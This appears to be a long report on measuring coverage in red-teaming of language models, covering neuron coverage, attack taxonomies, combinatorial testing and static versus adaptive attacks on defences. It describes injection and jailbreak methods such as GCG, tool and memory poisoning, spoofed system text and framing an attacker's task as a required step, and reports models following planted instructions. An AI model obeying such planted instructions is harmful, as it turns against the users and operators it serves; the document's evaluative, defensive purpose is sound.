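Chen and colleagues then ran a more realistic experiment with 231 real faults. They built suites by adding a test only if it covered something new, and compared them with the same number of tests chosen at random. The suites built for coverage were more likely to find the fault. But when they removed tests from a suite that had found a fault, keeping its coverage the same, the smaller suite often missed that fault.

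Together, the studies support using coverage to choose the next test much more than to decide when to stop testing. Even Inozemtseva and Holmes, the most sceptical, recommended it for finding parts of a program that need more tests.

### Coverage as a guide for the search

A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to another program to see whether any of them make it crash. The early ones altered inputs blindly. American Fuzzy Lop, a free fuzzer released in 2013, made it popular to guide the alterations by coverage. It works roughly like this:

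1. Start with a queue of sample inputs, such as a few valid image files.
2. Take one from the queue and change it slightly, for example by overwriting or deleting a few bytes.
3. Run the program on the changed file and record which branches it takes.
4. If the file has reached a new branch, add it to the queue. If the program crashes, save the file so that a programmer can look at it.
5. Go back to step 2.

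Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with the four letters BOOK. A fuzzer that tries random four-byte sequences needs about 256^4, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average to pass. Suppose instead that the program compares the letters one at a time, so that each correct letter leads to a new branch. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a file that begins with B and continues from there. If it changes one of the four bytes at random in each attempt, it needs about 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts on average for each letter, or about 4,100 in total.

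Coverage serves a different purpose in fuzzing than in a test report. The fuzzer uses it to decide which inputs to develop further, and if it is a poor guide, the search takes longer. A crash is good evidence of a bug however the fuzzer found it, so the result doesn't depend on assuming that a high coverage percentage means the program is safe.

Most fuzzing ends without a crash, so people who want to know which fuzzer is best often compare coverage instead of bugs found. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, checked whether this works. They ran each of 10 fuzzers on each of 24 programs 20 times, for 23 hours per run, which took about 13 years of processor time. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which the researchers reduced to 235 bugs by removing duplicates, partly by hand.

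Over the course of each run, coverage and the number of bugs found had an average correlation of 0.91, partly because neither number can fall during a run. When the researchers ranked the fuzzers by coverage and again by bugs found, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.50. The fuzzer that covered the most code was often not the one that found the most bugs.

The fuzzers started from good sample files, so within the first 15 minutes they had also reached most of the branches they would ever reach. Finding bugs took much longer. Böhme and colleagues noted that a fuzzer may keep finding bugs after coverage stops growing, and cited an earlier study of random testing in which more than half the bugs appeared while branch coverage rose from 90% to 94%.

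A newer study, *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026), makes coverage look better. Madadi, Lee and colleagues, again including Böhme, suspected that the ranking of fuzzers by bugs found was itself unreliable, because bugs are rare and finding one is partly luck. They repeatedly split the test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They did this for the 2022 data, from Google's FuzzBench platform, and for new runs on Magma, a collection of programs with 138 known bugs.

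| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| By coverage | By coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| By bugs | By bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| By coverage | By bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage rankings were much better than bug rankings at predicting which fuzzers would find the most bugs in other programs. On Magma, the two were about equally good. Noise in the bug counts therefore probably explains much of the weak agreement in the 2022 study.

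This is a good reason to use coverage to compare search tools. If something similar holds for language models, a developer could sensibly choose between two automated attack programs by how many different kinds of behaviour each provokes. But the better of two fuzzers may still miss most of a program's bugs, and Madadi and colleagues didn't test whether high coverage means that few remain.

### Why code coverage doesn't work for a language model

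A language model runs on a fairly short program that multiplies numbers representing the text by the model's weights, layer after layer, and repeats this for each new token. The weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine what the model writes, and the code only does the arithmetic. When a reader asks the library's chatbot for a good novel, the model runs the same lines of code as when a tester tricks it into naming the murderer. One harmless prompt can therefore give nearly 100% statement coverage of the model's program.

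Counting weights instead of lines doesn't help. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights in every layer, so one prompt uses nearly all of them. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some blocks of weights. A tester could count the blocks used, but a few pages of varied text would probably use almost all of them.

Code coverage is still useful for the ordinary software around a model. The library's testers never tried the feature that reads web reviews, and a coverage tool would have shown them that none of that feature's code had run.

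### Neuron coverage

In 2017 a testing tool called DeepXplore introduced a measure designed for neural networks. A neuron in such a network is a unit that calculates a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. DeepXplore counts a neuron as covered if at least one test pushes its activation above a chosen threshold. For a set of tests *T*, a set of neurons *N* and a threshold *t*, neuron coverage is

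NC(*T*) = (number of neurons *n* in *N* with activation(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one test *x* in *T*) / (number of neurons in *N*)

Suppose a network has four neurons, and the highest activations they reach in any test are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, coverage is 75%. The same tests give 50% with a threshold of 0.75 and 100% with a threshold of 0.05, so a coverage figure can't be interpreted without its threshold.

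A more serious problem is that a neuron isn't much like a line of code. A faulty line can do harm only when it runs, so a test that never runs it can't find the fault. A network's mistakes usually come from many neurons acting together. If a network has 1,000 neurons and each is either above or below its threshold, there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible activation patterns. Two well-chosen tests might activate every neuron at least once, reaching 100% neuron coverage while covering only two of those patterns.

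DeepXplore used coverage to guide a search, as a fuzzer does. It looked for inputs that activated new neurons and also made several networks trained for the same task disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. This found many errors, but it was unclear how much coverage contributed. Zenan Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that the errors probably came from the deliberate search for difficult inputs. When they used natural inputs, they found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of mistakes it exposed. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test inputs designed to increase neuron coverage, and found that higher coverage went with fewer detected errors and less natural inputs. Unlike code coverage, neuron coverage may therefore be a poor guide even for choosing the next test.

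### Attempts to measure coverage inside language models

These studies mostly used image classifiers and other small networks. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that many of the existing measures were impractical for language models, which are far larger. Some of these measures record the range of values each neuron takes across all the training data, then check how much of that range the tests reach. Storing the internal states for 8,000 prompts, equivalent to about 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes.

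The simpler measures were still usable. In a preliminary experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model from 2023, 200 prompts of each of four kinds: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests the model would normally refuse, and jailbreaks, which were the same kind of harmful request with a string of characters added to get past the refusal. They used a program to group the prompts by the model's internal activity, without labels for the four kinds. In the early layers, the plain harmful requests and the jailbreaks fell into the same group. By the last layer they had separated, while the ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed together throughout.

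Neuron coverage also differed markedly between ordinary prompts and jailbreaks. The researchers used this difference to build a detector that classified prompts with an average accuracy of 93.61% and could work from the first token of the model's answer. They also proposed using coverage to decide which tests to run first and to guide the search for new jailbreaks, as a fuzzer would.

The detector is a useful result because it shows that the jailbreaks in the study left a recognisable trace in the model's activity. It doesn't show that a red team with 90% neuron coverage has found most of the jailbreaks, or even more of them than a team with 60%. All the jailbreaks in the grouping experiment came from one attack method, so another attack family might leave a different trace or none that stands out.

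More recent work shows how unsettled the subject is. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, describes the use of these measures on modern language models as largely unexplored. It gives a general definition that fits all of them. A measure first divides the network into units, then gives each unit a score for how the tests exercised it, and adds up the scores:

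coverage(*T*) = score(unit 1, *T*) + score(unit 2, *T*) + … + score(unit *m*, *T*)

DeepXplore's measure uses neurons as its units. It scores each neuron 0 or 1, then divides the total by the number of neurons to give a percentage. Someone has to choose the units and the scoring rule, and the definition doesn't guarantee that either is related to failures.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) instead counts the requirements written in a prompt, using a language model to judge whether a test checks each one. The model calculates how surprising the test is given all the requirements, then recalculates with one requirement emphasised. If the test becomes less surprising by at least a set amount, it counts as covering that requirement. For example, emphasising the rule against spoilers should make a test about revealing the end of a novel less surprising, but emphasising the rule about borrowing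 records should make little difference.

Suppose the library's chatbot has those two rules, and its testers have written 200 tests about spoilers and none about borrowing records. This measure should put coverage at 50% and show which rule has no tests. If the testers then wrote one weak test about borrowing records, coverage would rise to 100%, although an attacker might still get the records with almost any other question.

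### What a coverage figure can still show

A test can't find a bug in code it never runs. Likewise, if nobody on a red team has sent the chatbot a message in Welsh, the team can't have found a weakness that appears only in Welsh, however the model works. Concluding from a few passed tests that the chatbot is safe in Welsh is much riskier, because it assumes that the model treats all Welsh messages alike. Even in ordinary software, tests with full coverage miss many bugs.

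Low coverage is also only useful to know about if testers can act on it. A programmer can read an untested line of code and write a test for it, but hardly anyone could look at an inactive neuron and write a prompt to activate it. A new jailbreak may well use only neurons that earlier tests activated, in a new combination. Lists that people can read, such as languages, product features, types of harm and written rules, are therefore a better basis for coverage than neurons. A red team that has tested four of a product's ten languages knows to test the other six. Once it has tested all ten, the list shows no gaps, but every language may still have jailbreaks.

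## Lists of known attacks, and attacks that fall outside them

A taxonomy sorts known attacks into categories, and a red team can report its coverage as the percentage of those categories it tested. That percentage depends heavily on how the taxonomy divides the attacks.

Regrouping a list of attacks can change the coverage figure without any new testing. Suppose the library's testers have a list of ten attack families and have tried six, which is 60%. The six include fiction, which they tried in ten genres, but not foreign languages. Splitting fiction into its ten genres gives a list of 19 entries, of which the testers have tried 15, so coverage rises to 79%. Splitting foreign languages into ten languages instead also gives 19 entries, but the testers have tried only six, so coverage falls to 32%. Merging the original ten families into five broad ones could raise coverage to 100%, as long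 as each contains something the testers tried.

The percentage also depends on what counts as covering a category. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report "full category coverage" for an automated attack program. They chose six categories of failure, such as leaking data and misusing tools, and counted a category as covered once at least one prompt had caused that failure. Six successful prompts could therefore give 100% coverage. Under this rule, high coverage means the model failed in most categories, and a model that never leaks data can't reach 100% however thoroughly anyone tests it. A developer who counts attempts instead would want high coverage with no successful attacks.

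### An audit of public benchmarks

Four researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks built a much larger list and used it to check what public benchmarks test. (A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models or defences.) Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, published in May, started from 932 research papers from 2023 to early 2026. The papers came from a database of attacks run by Promptfoo, a maker of AI testing tools. They proceeded in four steps:

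1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and listed the attacks it named, leaving out those that tamper with a model's training. This gave 6,366 mentions in 863 papers.
2. The researchers merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 groups. One well-known method, GCG, which searches for a string of characters that gets a request past a model's refusals, had appeared under 29 names.
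3. Gemini sorted most of the groups into a taxonomy of 507 categories that the researchers had designed. No attack in the papers fitted 106 of these. The researchers had included them because other security literature described such attacks or because they seemed possible.
4. They placed the 507 categories on a grid of 24 cells, with a row for each of four goals an attacker might have and a column for each of six kinds of defence the attack gets around.

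The table shows the number of categories in each cell. A tick marks the cells that at least one of three main benchmarks tests.

| Attacker's goal | Plain instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images and sound | Planted in outside material | Model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get forbidden answers | 78 ✓ | 108 ✓ | 125 ✓ | 53 ✓ | 0 | 13 |
| Take over tools and actions | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 ✓ | 0 |
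| Steal information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 ✓ | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, which has 18 attack methods, covers four cells in the top row, two of them only lightly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection against agents, cover the same two cells. Together the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. Iyer and colleagues checked three more benchmarks, which added no new cells.

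No benchmark covers any of the attacks in the bottom row, which make a model slow or expensive to run, for example by getting it to reason at great length. One published attack made models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while their answers stayed correct. A benchmark that only checks the answers would record that attack as unsuccessful, so covering this row requires measuring time and cost.

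The same benchmarks can also score 17% or about 80%. Leaving out the two cells that HarmBench covers only lightly gives 4 of 24, or 17%. Counting categories instead of cells gives about 80%, because the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 categories. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since the number of categories in a cell depends on how much researchers have studied it rather than on how dangerous the attacks are.

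That is a good objection to the 80% figure, but counting cells is also flawed because it treats every cell as equally important. Many attacks in the last column require access to the model's internals, which someone using a chatbot through a website doesn't have. The library could reasonably leave those attacks out of its denominator, but a company that publishes its model's weights would have to include them.

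One ticked cell, stealing information through planted material, contains no categories. Two of the benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues audited contain such attacks, so the sorting probably put them in the cell above, which has 45 categories. Iyer and colleagues instead describe the empty cell as a gap in the papers they collected.

### How reliable the audit is

Two experts checked 200 of Gemini's classifications, and the paper reports an accuracy of 92%. But the experts applied different standards, and one accepted 92% of the classifications while the other accepted 72%. On 115 attacks that both classified, they chose the same category 70% of the time and the same cell 86% of the time. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 classified the 200 attacks again, its category matched Gemini's for 63% of them, its cell for 80.5% and its row for 94.5%.

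The number of attacks in any one category is therefore quite uncertain. The 25% figure is more reliable because the researchers placed the benchmarks on the grid by hand after reading their documentation.

An expert also read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to count. Gemini had listed 76 of these, or 89%, and the nine it missed were all lesser-known. The database has larger gaps. A separate survey cited 26 papers on relevant attacks, and only eight were in the database. The attacks in the other 18 had still entered the taxonomy through later papers that discussed them.

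Iyer and colleagues also estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy. They call this an apparent rate and warn that it may be too low, because Gemini tends to miss obscure attacks and new attacks are often obscure.

A more serious problem is that the 18% depends on how often papers discuss old attacks. It is 1,173 divided by 6,366. The 1,173 are mentions in which a paper presents an attack as its own invention, while the 6,366 also include every mention of somebody else's attack. If every paper invented one attack and discussed four old ones, the rate would be 20%, whether all the inventions needed new categories or none did. When each group of attacks is counted only once, 1,133 of 2,521, or 45%, were still classed as new after the researchers' checks.

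The figures are better evidence that researchers are still inventing attacks, or at least think they are. The rate fell to 14.7% in the second half of 2024, then rose every half-year, reaching 20.4% in early 2026. If researchers were running out of new attacks, the rate should have kept falling.

### Prompt injections sorted by wording

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) used a different principle for PIAtlas, a taxonomy that covers only prompt injection. They assumed the attacker has already decided what to make the model do, and asked which other parts of the text the attacker could change to make it comply. This gave six classes, shown here with the example of the publisher who hides an instruction in a book review.

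| Class | What the attacker changes | What the publisher might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Mark it as more important than any other |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | Format it like a message from the library's own system |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read it | Write it in another language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claim that the head librarian has approved it |
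| Scenario framing | The situation | Ask the chatbot to play a character who loves the book |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer | Demand an answer that begins with the book's title |

The six classes divide into 34 techniques, and an attack can use several. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label 4,663 attack templates (reusable wordings with a gap for the attacker's request) from 13 benchmarks. On a sample of 300 records, agreement between its labels and the first author's was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect. This is reassuring, but the first author was the only person who checked the labels and had helped to design the categories.

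The agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences included attacks from only two to four of the six classes, and none contained scenario framing. Even four is generous, because Damianakis and Psounis counted a class if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates used it. AgentDojo, for example, qualified for obfuscation with three templates out of 36.

Iyer and colleagues put AgentDojo in 2 of the 24 cells in their grid (8%), while in PIAtlas it covers 4 of 6 classes (67%). InjecAgent also covers 8% of the grid, but only 33% of the PIAtlas classes. AgentDojo is therefore twice as broad as InjecAgent by PIAtlas, but no broader by the grid. Both lists are reasonable, but they sort attacks differently. The grid separates attacks by goal and puts nearly all prompt injection in one column, while PIAtlas ignores the goal and classifies attacks only by how the attacker wrote the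 text.

Measured coverage also depends heavily on the level of detail. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which describes an automated attacker that sweeps through this taxonomy, reports a run that succeeded with all 6 classes, 31 of 34 techniques (91%) and 78 of 132 sub-techniques (59%).

Attackers facing a real defence may also choose different techniques from the people who write benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of these, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates, and structural spoofing in 76%, compared with 35%. Only about 2% of distinct submissions to the contest succeeded, so the percentages measure how often people tried each technique rather than how often it worked. The gap still suggests that benchmarks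 test obfuscation far too little.

PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how an injection reaches the model. A red team could try all 34 techniques in web reviews and report 100% coverage without ever testing email attachments. This is a serious omission for a coverage claim. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that none needed more than three of the six classes. In many of the incidents, the attack worked because of how it was delivered, for example in text hidden from human readers.

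### Combining techniques

The median benchmark template in PIAtlas combines three techniques, so testing each technique separately leaves out much of what attackers do. The number of ways to choose two or three techniques from 34 is

pairs: (34 × 33) / 2 = 561

triples: (34 × 33 × 32) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 5,984

If a list has 34 techniques, a red team that sends one prompt for each, with no other technique in it, covers all of them but none of the pairs. A prompt that combines three techniques covers three pairs and one triple, so it takes at least 187 such prompts to cover all 561 pairs and 5,984 to cover every triple.

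Testing this many combinations is possible. The public contest before the launch of Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts, enough to try every triple about 16 times if they were spread evenly. But contestants tend to develop whatever seems to be working, and some triples may make no sense as a message.

Software testers have a method for covering combinations of settings with far fewer tests than trying every combination would take. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, three or more cause progressively fewer, and nearly all failures involve at most six. For example, one medical device failed when its altitude setting was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute, though neither setting caused trouble by itself. If no failure involves more than three factors, testers can find them all by covering every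 combination of three settings.

One test can cover many combinations of settings. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a NIST talk by Kuhn, uses the example of ten on-off settings. Testing every configuration takes 2^10 = 1,024 tests. There are 120 ways to choose three of the settings and eight on-off patterns for each choice, which makes 960 three-setting combinations. Each test fixes all ten settings, so it covers 120 of these combinations, and a well-designed set of 13 tests, called a covering array, covers all 960.

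The saving grows with the number of settings. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing* covers every three-way combination of 34 on-off switches with only 33 tests. PIAtlas also has 34 techniques, but replacing 5,984 prompts with 33 depends on several assumptions that are doubtful for attacks on language models.

A test in a covering array typically has about half its switches on. Here that means a single message that combines about 17 techniques, such as writing in code, using another language, speaking as a fictional character and claiming official approval. The model might not understand the message, or a filter might block it because of one technique and hide that three of the others would have worked together. Covering arrays work best when a fault shows up regardless of the other settings.

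The method also assumes that one test of a combination is enough, which isn't true of language models. NIST's evidence about the number of factors comes from ordinary software such as browsers, servers and medical devices, and jailbreaks may not follow the same pattern. The list of factors must be complete as well. Even for ordinary software, NIST warns that finding every defect isn't guaranteed.

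Combinatorial testing is more useful when every test must contain exactly one entry from each list. A prompt always asks for some harm, in some language, and usually has one main technique. In the earlier example of 40 harms, 25 attack families and 10 languages, a team that wants to cover every pair needs at least 40 × 25 = 1,000 prompts, one for each harm with each family. If it rotates the languages systematically, the same 1,000 prompts also pair every language with every harm and every family. That is a tenth of the 10,000 possible combinations, so the team could still miss a weakness that requires one particular harm, family and language together.

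Developers of testing tools have begun to use combinatorial testing. *ASTRAL* (2025) describes a program that generates safety tests, sorts them by type of harm, writing style and persuasion technique, and uses combinatorial testing to limit the number of tests needed as these categories are combined. However, *TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind on neural networks aimed for variety and coverage and didn't try to predict how a combination would affect the model.

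### Testing with families left out of training

Researchers can measure how well a defence handles unlisted attacks by leaving one family of attacks out of its training and then testing it on that family.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to resist prompt injections, using a fixed set of attacks and new ones generated by an automated attacker. The attacker earned a reward for each success and ended up producing variations on just two templates.

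The training worked against attacks like those it included, but for one family it left out, the attack success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. He and colleagues concluded that the model had learned narrow rules tied to the two templates, and that training attacks need to be varied as well as successful.

The rise is only five percentage points, in one small model, and the same training helped against most other unfamiliar attacks. The average success rate across the fixed attacks that He and colleagues had left out fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. Training on known attacks can therefore help against unknown ones on average and still weaken the defence against one family. A good average can hide that weakness, and a developer can only discover it by testing that family.

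He and colleagues then trained the model to check whether each action served the user's original request. This reduced the average success rate of the unfamiliar fixed attacks to about 4%. Such a defence depends less on recognising an attack, so it should be less vulnerable to gaps in the list. An attacker that revised its attempts still succeeded 27.5% of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the automated attacker for variety and periodically trained a fresh model on its attacks. The success rate of another left-out attack family fell from 50% to 20% during the run. Without the reward for variety, it rose from 20% to 25%. The two runs started 30 points apart and ended only five apart, so this is weaker evidence that rewarding variety helps than the first run's fall suggests.

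In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis cite HarmBench's finding that training a model on attacks protected it least against attacks unlike those in the training. They also report that after Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results, the model became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. Testing only tool results would have shown an improvement.

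SecAlign is a defence against prompt injection. Its developers trained it on two simple kinds of attack and reported that it also resisted stronger ones it hadn't seen, but attackers later broke its successor by adapting their attacks to the defence. Leaving one known family of attacks out of training is therefore a fairly mild test, because people designed those attacks without the defence in mind.

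### Families that arrived after the tests

Many lists of attacks on language models were reasonable at the time but soon out of date. In 2022, one of the earliest papers on prompt injection described attacks that a user typed to make a model abandon its task or reveal its instructions. In 2023, other researchers showed that an attacker could plant instructions in web pages and documents without ever talking to the model. A red team that had tried every known way of typing an attack would not have tested this.

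GCG, which appeared in 2023, finds meaningless strings that people writing lists of tricks had little reason to include. HackAPrompt, a large public contest that year, produced a list of 29 techniques with no category for social engineering. In 2024, another group published a list of 40 persuasion techniques, many borrowed from research on how people persuade one another.

HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo all appeared in 2024. In April 2025, a security company described "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which an agent may read before it uses the tool. Other researchers planted instructions in an agent's memory, where they can affect later conversations. Attacks that make reasoning models think for far too long became prominent around the same time, and Iyer and colleagues found in 2026 that none of the six benchmarks they audited tested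 for them.

Many of these families became possible only when systems gained a new feature. Memory poisoning required agents with memories, and attacks that waste a model's reasoning required models that reasoned at length. Some gaps are therefore predictable. If the library gives its chatbot a memory of past readers' questions, the testers should assume that their old list no longer covers the product, even if no attack on that memory is known yet. GCG and the persuasion techniques were harder to anticipate because they worked through the existing text box.

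### Are the new attacks really new?

A sceptic could reply that most "new" attacks are old ones renamed or recombined. There is a lot of evidence for this, including the 29 names for GCG. Damianakis and Psounis compared the six classes in PIAtlas with 44 earlier taxonomies and lists containing 1,488 categories. Of these categories, 779 fitted at least one of the six classes, while the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the attack reached the model. None required a seventh class. Damianakis and Psounis also classify tool poisoning as a familiar kind of text arriving by a new route.

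In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery measured how one class of jailbreaks changed a model's internal activity and used the result to counteract jailbreaks. This also weakened classes with very different wording, which suggests that they may share a mechanism. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* goes further and reports a universal mechanism, in which attacks suppress a feature inside the model that is associated with refusing. If that is right, a defence that protects this feature might stop jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

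The evidence from PIAtlas is weaker than it looks, because Damianakis and Psounis assign any attack that fits no other class to instruction manipulation. They can do this because every prompt injection contains an instruction. They would add a seventh class only for a new way of influencing the model that recurs in at least three independent sources and calls for a different kind of defence. A new attack could succeed for months before it met these requirements, and a new route to the model would never meet them because the taxonomy does not cover routes.

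The shared mechanism inside models also has limits. It concerns jailbreaks, where the model has been trained to refuse a request. Many prompt injections involve nothing the model should normally refuse. For example, recommending a book is acceptable unless the reason is a publisher's hidden instruction. Protecting the model's refusals also wouldn't fix a separate classifier that fails to recognise a disguised request. Defences based on internal activity, like other defences, can have trouble with attacks they haven't seen. *Steering Beyond the Support* reports that existing methods, which learn from a fixed set of jailbreaks, fail on unfamiliar ones.

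A coverage claim depends less on whether an attack is original than on whether earlier tests would have predicted its result. Attacks in the same category can be very different. When Damianakis and Psounis used a program to group templates by similarity of wording and structure, templates from different benchmarks almost never landed in the same group, even if they used exactly the same techniques (0.3% of cases, compared with 15% for random pairs). The grouping measured the text and not how a model would respond to it, but the result is a reason to doubt that one template can represent all the others with the same label.

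A short list of the broad ways to influence a model may last for years, and a red team that has ignored one of six classes can easily fix the gap. A list of specific techniques is less reassuring, because each new technique can be combined with all the old ones. The 30 public techniques that Anthropic's partner tried against Fable 5 make 435 pairs. Even if UK AISI's successful jailbreak had only combined two of them, testing each one separately would not have covered it.

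## Fixed checklists compared with adaptive search

A red team with a list of attacks can send each one once and count how many work, or it can keep revising the ones that fail. Revising them usually breaks more defences, but testers may then spend all their time on one part of the list.

### The two procedures

A list of attacks that testers fix before testing begins is a static test set. They use it like a checklist:

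1. Collect attacks, usually ones that worked against earlier models.
2. Combine each attack with each forbidden request, such as asking how a particular novel ends.
3. Send every resulting prompt once.
4. Judge the answers, by hand or with a program, and report the share of attacks that succeeded.

An adaptive attack changes in response to how the target behaves. Either a person or a program can carry one out:

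1. Propose one or more attacks.
2. Send them and observe the responses.
3. Score how close each response came to the goal.
4. Revise the most promising attacks and return to step 2, until one succeeds or the attempts run out.

Suppose a tester asks the library's chatbot for a sequel to a detective novel, hoping it will name the murderer from the original. The chatbot writes the sequel but never mentions the original case. In a static test, this is a failed attack. A tester who can adapt has learned that the chatbot will write sequels, so she next asks for a scene in which the detective looks back on that case.

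Checklists are good for comparisons. If two models receive the same prompts, any large difference in their results is probably due to the models rather than the testers. A developer can easily rerun the list after every update and always knows which attacks it has tried. An adaptive search sends different prompts to each model, and its results depend on how good the attacker is. But it tests a defence against an opponent who responds to it, as real attackers do.

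Google DeepMind gets some of both advantages by reusing the attack programs instead of the prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes adaptive attacks that the company runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. SecurityWeek reported that one of these programs succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. This is good evidence that the newer model is harder for that program to attack, although a different attacker might find a smaller improvement.

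Comparisons based on checklists can also mislead. Cisco (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages. The difference between the two success rates varied by model, from about 35 percentage points in one direction to 55 in the other. A model that does well on a checklist of single messages may therefore do badly against an attacker who continues the conversation.

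Checklists also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests. Once two models both block nearly every attack on a list, the list can't show which is more robust.

Developers still use such lists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) measured prompt injection with the default attack from AgentDojo, one of the 2024 benchmarks. The attack is a fixed template that presents the attacker's request as an important instruction. In this test, it never succeeded against the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It succeeded 17.9% of the time against the earlier DeepSeek V4 Flash, but only 0.5% of the time when the agent's instructions included a short policy to ignore commands in the material it read. Similar defences had looked just as effective until somebody attacked them adaptively.

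### Twelve defences under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

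The researchers ran the adaptive loop in four ways. The first used the model's internal calculations to find which changes to a prompt would help. The second trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for good ones. The third kept a collection of attacks, had a language model alter them, and retained the best. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 people. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

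Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, only change the text that the model receives. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

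One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching shows why the static result was so misleading. The attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help, because the agent carries out the attacker's task in order to fulfil that request. The defence works against attacks that distract the model from the user's task, and most of the static attacks were apparently of that kind.

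The contestants also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. People succeeded in every contest scenario, while the static attack succeeded in none.

A third defence, RPO, adds text that its developers optimised to block a collection of known attacks. Two of the automated methods beat it 96% and 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these three defences and without them. The added text could block a fixed set of prompts, but this protection didn't extend to new ones.

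The researchers checked every successful attack by hand to make sure that it hadn't merely fooled the scoring program. Their results can't be used to rank the defences, because they tested different defences with different attacks and benchmarks. They argue that a defence can't be considered robust if any version of the adaptive loop beats it. But surviving one search doesn't show that a defence is robust, because another search may beat it.

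At its launch, Fable 5 withstood a static set of 30 public techniques, but UK AISI jailbroke it within hours.

### Franco's study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published a larger comparison of static and adaptive attacks on these models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open model without the usual refusals wrote the adaptive attacks and the persuasive ones. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

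| Attack | Use of the target's responses | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises, such as codes and stock role-play | None | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Persuasion in a single message | None | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Repeated refinement | Rewrites a prompt after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% |
| Tree search | Develops several prompts and drops the weak ones | 8.52% | 5.02% |

The figures for repeated refinement cover only some of the requests, because Franco did not complete those tests for either model.

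The table exaggerates the difference between the static disguises and the tree search. Franco tried six disguises on every request and counted each as a separate attempt, for 46,956 attempts per model, but counted a whole tree search as one attempt, however many prompts it sent. The 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 came from at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%, and the 17 against Fable 5 from at most 0.2%. Per request, tree search still succeeded at least eight times as often against Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as often against Fable 5.

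It is less clear how much of this advantage came from adapting. Just over half of the tree search's successes against Fable 5 came at its first step. In the usual version of this method, the attacker writes its first prompts before seeing any of the target's responses. Many of these successes may therefore have needed only a new prompt tailored to the request, without feedback.

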